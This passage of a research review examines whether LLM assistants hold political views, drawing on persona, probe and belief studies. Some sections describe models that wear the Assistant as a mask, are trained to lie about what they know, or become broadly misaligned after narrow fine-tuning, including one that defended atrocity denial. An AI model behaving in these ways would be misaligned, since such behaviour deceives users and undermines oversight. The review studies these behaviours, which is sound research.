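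The closest evidence comes from a study of preferences by Gilg and colleagues, described in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026). The study found a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. For the default Assistant, the reading was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model adopted an evil persona, the reading for phishing was high. A single direction can therefore track the preferences of two characters with opposite tastes, as the inference requires.

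However, the result also suggests that the Assistant's stance may consist of rating liberal policies slightly higher than conservative ones, without the Assistant having a position of its own on the ideology direction. The preference direction tracks how much the current character likes something, not where that character sits on a scale. Similarly, Kozlowski and colleagues found that a persona changed which side's words Llama placed near "good". A probe trained on senators would miss such a stance, but a preference probe might detect it if researchers took readings while the model processed liberal and conservative bills.

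Two tests described earlier could refute the inference. The probe trained on senators might fail to detect a difference in slant between left-leaning and right-leaning versions of a model, or the Assistant's slant might remain after researchers move the Assistant to a centrist's position on the direction. Researchers might also find another direction that predicts the Assistant's slant in each version but cannot rank senators, which would suggest that post-training had created a separate store for the Assistant's politics. The persona selection model could still be correct, because it allows for some new learning, but researchers could no longer use that probe to measure a model's slant.

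### A mask or a simulation

Even if the Assistant has a stance, the model behind it may have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing views. In one, the model is a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. It plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. In the other, the model is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is a character in that simulation. The system has no goals, so any goals in the text belong to the characters.

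On an intermediate view, the model has a simple mechanism, a router, that chooses which character answers. The choice can serve a goal that none of the characters has. For example, developers might train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies about the Olympics, or it could learn to route those questions to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who can honestly deny knowing about them.

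A router could also produce political balance without a centrist character. If a model gave tax questions to a conservative character and climate questions to a liberal one, its default stance could average 0 even though neither character was near the centre on the topics it handled.

The best evidence against a purely neutral simulation comes from a coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability exercise (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The message broke off just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants with different tasks and the sides of the coin swapped, it consistently favoured the task that the Assistant prefers. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

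This is striking because the text belongs to the user, not the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, that it may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. They are unsure which explanation is right and don't think observations like this one do much to settle the question.

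Leakage would matter most for politics, because it could give every voice a slant, as in the invented Model 4. The coin toss would test this well. A message could state that a senator will vote for a gun law if the coin lands heads and against it if it lands tails. A fair coin doesn't depend on the senator's opinions, so political knowledge gives the model no reason to favour either vote. If the post-trained model favours one vote even when heads and tails are swapped, and the base model doesn't, post-training has created a political preference that extends beyond the Assistant's own turn.

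### Finding the Assistant among 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant's place among other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. In each role, the model answered 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, under each of five system prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role. The researchers then represented each role as a point in activation space by averaging the model's activations over the answers that did.

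They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The leading direction was very similar in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards one end and bards and ghosts towards the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle on the others.

For their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a simpler definition that gives a similar direction:

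Assistant Axis = average activations of the default Assistant - average activations of the fully played roles

Steering the models slightly away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt a role fully, so a model playing a lawyer was less likely to mention being an AI. Steering them further often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Conversations could also move the models along the axis. Coding and how-to questions kept them near the Assistant, while emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own processes tended to move them away.

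The axis seems to exist before post-training introduces the Assistant. When the base version of Gemma processed the post-trained version's answers, its activations varied along nearly the same directions as the post-trained version's. Steering base models towards the Assistant's end of the axis made helpful human characters, such as consultants and coaches, more likely. This supports the claim that post-training selects from characters the model already has.

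The axis does not show where the Assistant stands politically, because Lu and colleagues did not use political position to construct it. The judge rated how fully the model played a role, not how left-wing its answers were. "Moderate" is among the five traits closest to Gemma's Assistant, but so are "calm" and "methodical", and a socialist can be calm and methodical. Principal component analysis also finds only the main differences within a sample, so a left-right direction could easily exist in these models without standing out among roles such as ghost, hive and consultant.

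Researchers could check whether the two directions are related. If both have length 1 and θ is the angle between them, then steering by α along the Assistant Axis changes the ideology reading by

α × cos θ

At right angles, the reading doesn't change. Otherwise, raters would still have to check that the text changes too.

The axis could also help explain why a model writes too moderate a speech for Rand Paul. If the Assistant's default stance is moderating the speech, steering the model away from the Assistant should bring the speech closer to Paul's real position. If the model is instead wrong about Paul's views, steering should make the speech more theatrical without changing its politics.

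### Texts the Assistant claims as its own

A character can be one of many and still have a special status. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested this by asking Llama 3.1 70B Instruct whether it had written various texts. The model first summarised 30 news articles in one sentence each as 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare. It then judged the authorship of these summaries as each of these personas and as the ordinary Assistant, making 23 judges.

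In a preliminary test, the Assistant claimed authorship of its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, and of human-written ones with a probability near zero. The probability was 0.89 for summaries by the librarian persona and 0.05 for those by the pirate. Across the 22 personas, the Assistant claimed a persona's text less often the further that persona's activations were from its own (a correlation of -0.88, though the paper gives -0.83 in one place).

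Distance predicted the other personas' judgements much less well. For the most distinctive personas, such as the pirate and the dragon, a comparison with the Assistant worked better:

advantage = H(Assistant) - H(persona)

H is the model's average uncertainty about each next word of the text, measured first as the Assistant and then as the persona judging the text. A model playing a pirate tends to claim a text as its own when it finds the text more predictable as a pirate than as the Assistant.

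G. replaced the Assistant in this formula with each of the other 22 personas to check whether any persona could serve as the point of comparison. The Assistant ranked among the top three of the 23 candidates for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, but between 15th and 22nd for judges that resembled it. G. suggests that a distinctive persona decides whether it wrote a text by comparing itself with the Assistant as the obvious alternative author.

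The evidence is correlational and comes from a single model, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. But it does not fit well with the idea that the model treats the Assistant as just another senator on the map. It also offers a way to study which words a model marks as the Assistant's, something that ratings of political slant cannot show.

None of the personas is a declared partisan. A political version would need paragraphs on gun control that share the Assistant's usual style but take different sides. If the Assistant claimed to have written the mildly liberal ones most often, this would suggest that the model associates that position with the Assistant, but it would take a separate test to show whether the Assistant agrees with it.

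### One conversation, one persona or one model

So far, "the Assistant" has meant a single character that appears in millions of conversations, but whether it is a single thing is disputed. Beckmann and Butlin ask which entity an LLM's mental states would belong to, if it has any. They argue against the model as a whole, because its behaviour differs so much between contexts, and against the hardware, because one machine can serve many conversations and one conversation can move between machines. This leaves three serious candidates. The last column of the table applies their views to politics, which they do not discuss.

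| View | The holder of mental states | What the default stance would be |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | An average over many holders, like the mean opinion of an electorate |
| Instance-persona | The part of one conversation in which a particular persona is active | An average over many holders, without the parts in which another persona has taken over |
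| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce a particular persona, in whichever conversation they operate | The average position of one holder |

The main argument for the virtual instance is continuity. Within a conversation, attention heads carry information forward from earlier tokens, including plans for what to write next, and they continue to do so even if the model changes character. Beckmann and Butlin compare such a change to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. He kept his memories, and people normally regard him as still the same man.

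An advantage of the persona views is coherence. A conversation that drifts from the helpful Assistant into a very different character contains two incompatible sets of values, and it may be easier to explain if they are treated as belonging to two minds. The model-persona view also explains why a user who loses a conversation can start another and seem to find the same character again. Its weakness is that nothing connects the conversations, so one user could convince the Assistant of a claim while another convinced it of the opposite, and a single mind would hold both beliefs.

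Timoneda's finding that GPT moved its position on abortion towards each user's is a political counterpart to this. On the virtual instance view, two Assistants disagree with each other, as two voters might, while on the model-persona view, one Assistant tells each side what it wants to hear. The dispute affects whether the spread around the average answer counts as disagreement or inconsistency, but it doesn't affect the measurement of the default stance, because the answers and their average are the same on both views.

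Beckmann and Butlin also use "persona" more narrowly than most of this literature does, to mean a stable profile that recurs. They call a shallower performance on top of a persona, such as playing Charles Darwin, a role. A senator whom the model plays on request is probably a role in this sense, with the Assistant as the persona underneath, so it would be no surprise if the Assistant's stance affected the senator's speech. They acknowledge, though, that the evidence for distinct, stable personas is only partial.

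A small experiment by the same researchers suggests that a persona lasts through a conversation partly because the model draws on its own earlier turns. Over a long chat, Qwen 3 32B had drifted into calling itself a "ghost in the machine". The researchers shifted the stored activations for the model's earlier turns back towards the Assistant without changing the words. They then asked the model who it was. With the original activations, it called itself a ghost in all ten attempts, and with the edited activations, it called itself a language model in all ten.

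If political positions persist in the same way, an early answer could influence the later ones. A researcher who asks a model 60 questions in one conversation might then get a different result from one who starts a new conversation for each question.

### Beliefs about the world

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, argue for looking beyond the persona. Two equally helpful and harmless Assistants might give different advice about offering someone a second chance if one considers people basically good and the other considers them selfish. The researchers propose that such beliefs lie deeper than any persona, and that a persona draws on only some of them.

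Eight models from six companies, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered two surveys. The first has 18 items on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and 5,171 adults have also answered it. On average, the models rated the world lower than the adults did on all four qualities. The second has 42 questions covering 119 possible positions on subjects such as human nature, authority and morality. The models agreed with one another on about half of these positions, including that the social and political order is unjust.

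Lopez-Sola and colleagues then added one-sentence system prompts that told each model it was an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. The AI agent and philosopher prompts had no effect on the models' basic beliefs about the world, and the two accountant prompts caused only small shifts. Answers to the longer survey moved more, especially with the tax evasion prompt. The honest accountant prompt moved answers towards hierarchical authority, and both accountant prompts moved them towards a more human-centred view of nature.

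The basic beliefs hardly moved when the identity changed, but this is only weak support for the claim about depth, because there is little reason to expect a tax accountant to find the world less alive than a philosopher does. A better test would use identities that imply different basic beliefs, such as a recent victim of fraud and a contented monk. The researchers' 171-word contemplative prompt, which describes an outlook rather than a job, did raise the scores for "safe" and "alive".

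A comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 70B is also some evidence against the claim. The base model scored within the human range for "good", "safe" and "alive", while the post-trained version scored significantly lower on all three. If pre-training fixed these beliefs more firmly than post-training, as Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest it might, post-training should have changed them less than it did. The gloomy outlook could just as well be a trait of the Assistant. However, this is only one pair of models, and a base model may not answer a questionnaire the way a chatbot does.

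The claim about depth looks weakest for views on authority and nature, which are closer to political opinions than a belief that the world is alive is. A single sentence about tax accountancy was enough to shift them. The models' shared belief that the political order is unjust might still be deeper than the Assistant. If so, it should persist when a model answers the survey as Rand Paul and as Ilhan Omar, and both simulated politicians should sound more discontented with the political order than the real ones are.

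## Performing a political view and holding it

A model can argue against a gun law as Rand Paul and then for it as Ilhan Omar, and few people would take either speech for a view that the model holds. The Assistant's ordinary answers could be a performance of the same kind. Whether they are depends on what it takes to hold a view, and there are at least three standards to choose from:

- On a functional standard, a model holds a view if treating it as holding that view predicts its behaviour.
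- On a belief-theoretic standard, it holds a view if it has an internal state that answers to the world or to reasons and guides its other judgments.
- On a standard of depth, it holds a view if the view survives challenge and carries over to new cases.

### Predicting answers from a single belief

The functional standard comes from interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. This standard requires more than the stable pattern of answers that Aldahoul and colleagues call an ideology.

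*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested the standard on matters of fact. The models decided whether to screen patients for kidney disease, looked for the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicted the results of social science experiments. Each task had 500 cases, with 16 prompts per case. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

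The researchers assumed that one number, z, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. It runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief. The probability p of a "yes" decision is then

log(p / (1 - p)) = α + β × log(z / (1 - z))

They fitted α and β separately for each prompt and kept β positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. With α = 1.39 and β = 2, for example, a model accepts a bet 90% of the time if its belief is 0.6 and 20% of the time if its belief is 0.2.

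They then inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, so a single belief seems to summarize the capable models' answers well.

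A political version of the test might use a model's answers about some policies to estimate how strongly it favours gun control, then predict its votes on bills and its advice to a legislator. But a model playing a role could also pass. Debevc and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B, which scores -2.73 on the economic scale of the Political Compass without a persona, moved to -7.42 when it played a Marxist and to +6.94 when it played a supporter of laissez-faire. Treating the model as a Marxist predicts its answers very well while it plays that role.

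The standard separates the two cases better if the prediction also has to cover conversations without the persona instruction. The Marxism then fails the standard, because it disappears when the instruction is removed, and there is more reason to call the default stance the model's own.

Even so, part of a belief may last only as long as one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times before stating a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which reasoning the model had just written.

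### Whether predicting text can produce beliefs

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs at all, however predictable it is. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false.
2. The standard of correctness for a model's internal states depends on what the model is supposed to do.
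3. A pre-trained model is supposed to predict text.
4. Therefore, the standard for its internal states is good prediction, and none of them is a belief.

Beliefs differ from other states that represent the world, such as imagining, because a false belief is a mistake. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine being one without making any mistake.

Hofweber and colleagues accept that a model may well need an accurate picture of the world to predict text well, but they argue that the picture would still be judged by how well it predicts. Suppose newspapers kept reporting that crime was rising in a year when it fell. A model that represented crime as rising would predict the newspapers better, so the representation would function correctly as part of a text predictor even though it would be defective as a belief.

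Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object to a related argument, that models don't track the truth because they are trained to predict text. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet people track the truth in many areas as a by-product. Hofweber and colleagues could agree that a model tracks the truth as a means to prediction and still deny that truth is its standard. But the comparison with evolution challenges their premise about what the model is supposed to do. If human brain states can have truth as their standard even though evolution selected only for fitness, Hofweber and colleagues need to explain why a text predictor's states can't.

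The argument covers only base models. Hofweber and colleagues allow that a model may acquire beliefs if post-training rewards truthful answers, a camera connects it to its surroundings, or its developers deliberately train it on true texts. They add that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true, which may not connect the model closely enough to the truth.

This concession may not apply to politics. Developers reward a model for correctly naming the capital of France, but on abortion they often reward it for giving a balanced answer or one that reveals no side. By this standard, a chat model could have beliefs about geography but none about abortion, even if its answers on abortion consistently lean one way.

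Where a model does have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues measure their strength by asking "Is it the case that p?" and computing

credence = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

A model that would say yes 6% of the time, say no 2% of the time and otherwise decline has a credence of 0.75 on this measure. Like the rescaled questionnaire answers described earlier, the measure leaves out refusals. It also assumes that the model's answers are sincere, so it can't show whether the model is performing. Hofweber and colleagues say that it would fail for a model that lies.

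### Criteria for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model. They propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about things the model should know, such as which country Paris is in.
- **Coherence:** it treats a claim and its negation as opposites, and rewording a claim doesn't change the verdict.
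- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing text.

To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers change the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation was guiding its advice.

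Accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a probe reads a model's beliefs. One set of probes seemed to do so with over 80% accuracy on common facts, but this fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe can also learn a property other than truth, because true claims on settled questions are mostly also claims that most Westerners accept and anyone can verify online.

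Other researchers have tested coherence through behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, checks whether their answers stay consistent across related questions, and larger models pass this check more often. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) also tests whether changing one belief changes the beliefs that follow from it and leaves unrelated beliefs unchanged.

### Darwin and the luminiferous aether

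In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) combined a probe with behavioural tests to find out how far a model takes on a character's beliefs. They used historical characters because a model playing one can assert things that it has good reason to represent as false. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882, for example, can assert that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, as Darwin's contemporaries thought.

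For each character, the researchers sorted statements by whether they are true today and whether the character would have endorsed them. These are Sturgeon and colleagues' examples for Darwin:

| | Darwin would endorse it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

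The main comparison is between the two kinds of falsehood. They concern similar topics, so a difference in how the model treats them should come from the character's opinion. Each of the 15 characters had 120 statements of each kind. Ten characters were real people, including Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the key tests on Qwen 3 8B. They gave the models a character in four ways:

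- A system prompt described the character's era, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the first person, placed before the conversation, hinted at the character without naming it.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training, a heavier method, trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its own usual ones, then trained it on descriptions of itself written as the character.

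For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment. This happens when training on a narrow set of bad examples, here mostly bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. After this training, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of a set of open-ended questions, up from none.

The truth probe learned from 800 true and 800 false statements. The researchers rescaled its readings so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1:

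score = (reading - average false reading) / (average true reading - average false reading)

The scale sets the average reading for false statements to 0 and for true statements to 1. If those averages were originally -2 and +2, a claim whose reading rises from -1 to -0.8 moves from 0.25 to 0.30 on the scale, a shift of 0.05. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so each fine-tuned model got its own probe.

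There were two behavioural tests. The researchers put a false claim in the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A language model judged whether it defended the claim. In separate conversations, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from it. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claim defended | Claim used in reasoning |
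|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gave Llama a convincing character that identified itself correctly in 98% of answers, but it hardly changed which statements the probe rated as true. Prompting had a similar effect. It lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, but least for the character's own falsehoods, which suggests a slight shift towards the character's outlook. Emergent misalignment changed both the model's behaviour and what it represented as true.

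When challenged about the aether, the model fine-tuned to speak as Darwin withdrew its claim without leaving the role. It replied that Darwin was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. A misaligned model that had called Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities reasonable repeated that judgment when challenged.

### How much the aether results support

Darwin's retreat might be good acting. The prompt described him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so a faithful performance would include backing down. But modesty can't explain everything, because when a claim is still true today, the fine-tuned characters defended it 64.9% of the time, and they gave up mainly the false ones.

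The figure for Open Character Training is less certain than it appears in the table. The paper also reports the same 0.12 as a difference between the two kinds of falsehood, measured at an earlier layer than the other figures. At the later layer, that difference was 0.20 with a probe trained on the new model but only 0.04 with the original model's probe. Recalibrating the original probe raised the difference to 0.39, so the shift is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the method.

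Emergent misalignment changed the probe's readings more selectively than it changed behaviour. In Llama, denials of historical atrocities moved furthest towards "true" (0.29), while simple geography errors barely moved (0.01). The misaligned models defended both kinds of falsehood at high rates, so the challenge partly measured a general tendency to defend answers. The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast with role-play. After training on an equal number of examples written as Ada Lovelace, the Victorian mathematician, Llama defended her false beliefs 3.3% of the time, whereas a misaligned model defended its own falsehoods 45.8% of the time.

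It is also uncertain what the truth probe measures. The characters' falsehoods scored 0.43 after ordinary fine-tuning, which had raised them by only 0.05, so they started at about 0.38. That was already well above the average falsehood, perhaps because they sound plausible. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), detectors that read activations did much worse on 13 models with verified hidden beliefs than on models that researchers had merely prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

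Sturgeon and colleagues trained a separate probe to distinguish falsehoods a character would endorse from those the character would reject. The probe was right 95.2% of the time, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The model therefore represented what a character such as Darwin would say separately from what it represented as true. Any probe trained on politicians may have the same limitation. A direction that separates Paul from Omar, for example, may accurately indicate who would endorse a claim without indicating whether the model accepts it.

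### Claims with no agreed truth value

A truth probe can't settle whether a model holds a political view, because many political claims are evaluative. "The government should ban assault rifles" has no agreed truth value to train or check a probe against. For this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein exclude contested claims, such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", from tests of accuracy. Sturgeon and colleagues told the model that wrote their historical statements to leave out anything still debatable.

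Their statements for emergent misalignment included moral claims they labelled true, such as that torturing animals for entertainment is wrong. Almost everyone agrees with that claim, so a high reading could reflect truth, consensus or how often people write such things. On assault rifles these three differ, so a high reading would be hard to interpret.

The same difficulty affects an argument for consistency that Hofweber and colleagues use. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation. A common measure of error, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0:

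| | Error if the claim is true | Error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Credences of 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The consistent pair of answers is more accurate whichever way the facts turn out, so accuracy is a reason for a model to give consistent answers. That reason doesn't apply if there is no fact about whether the government should ban assault rifles. Another reason might be that nobody can act on two conflicting answers at once.

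Truth probes can still help with factual claims on which partisans disagree. For example, researchers could train a model to play a conservative who doubts the human role in climate change, then check whether the training changes how the model represents the evidence or only changes its answers. The behavioural tests are more useful for political value judgments, because they don't require anyone to know the right answer.

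### Training partisans by light and heavy methods

A political version of the Darwin experiment would create liberal and conservative personas by the same four methods, from a system prompt to Open Character Training. It could sort statements by the Assistant's usual answers instead of by present-day truth. For a conservative persona, the important comparison would then be between claims that a conservative endorses but the Assistant usually rejects and similar claims that both reject.

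The challenge would need to change as well. "Many experts disagree" gives no reason to change one's mind about gun control, and a model that holds firm may only be stubborn. A better test would compare this bare disagreement with a strong argument:

responsiveness = share of claims withdrawn after an argument - share withdrawn after bare disagreement

A model that withdraws 40% of its claims after an argument and 10% after bare disagreement scores 0.3, the difference between the two rates, and its stance looks more responsive to reasons. A model that withdraws claims equally often in both cases scores 0, whether it is agreeable and withdraws 60% or rigid and withdraws 5%. Judges from both parties would have to rate the arguments so that liberal and conservative claims are tested against equally strong ones.

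Researchers should give the untrained Assistant the same test. If it gives up its opinions on taxes as readily as the fine-tuned Darwin gave up the aether, but defends plain facts, then its default stance is shallow, even if it is stable across prompts.

There is already some evidence of transfer to unmentioned issues. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on left-leaning or right-leaning answers about one topic and measured its answers on others. The table gives the share of right-leaning answers after training on guns.

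| Topic of the test | After left-leaning training on guns | After right-leaning training on guns |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.1% | 88.3% |
| Economy | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| Immigration | 9.0% | 38.8% |
| Race | 0.9% | 31.1% |
| Science | 0.6% | 21.9% |
| Gender | 0.9% | 17.6% |

Training on guns evidently changed much more than answers about guns. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* offers a partial explanation. It reports that about 4% of the neurons it examined are general, affecting a model's stance on all the topics tested, while under 1% mainly affect a single topic. Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics by about 20%, so most of the spread must come from something else.

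Transfer alone doesn't distinguish holding a view from performing it. An actor playing a conservative, after rehearsing answers about guns, would also give conservative answers about taxes. If training selects a persona, as Marks and colleagues propose, a good performance would produce broad transfer too. Transfer is more informative when combined with other results, for example if the model also keeps its answers on taxes when someone disagrees without giving a reason and when it has no persona instruction.

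The remaining test is whether the view affects work that doesn't call for an opinion. Each trained model could write the rated summaries of socialist and free-market speeches proposed earlier, without a persona instruction. Summaries of gardening speeches would show whether the training had simply made the model worse at summarising. A difference in the political summaries would be evidence that the view guides other judgments. Finding no difference would prove less, because a conservative editor can summarise a socialist's speech fairly and remain a conservative.
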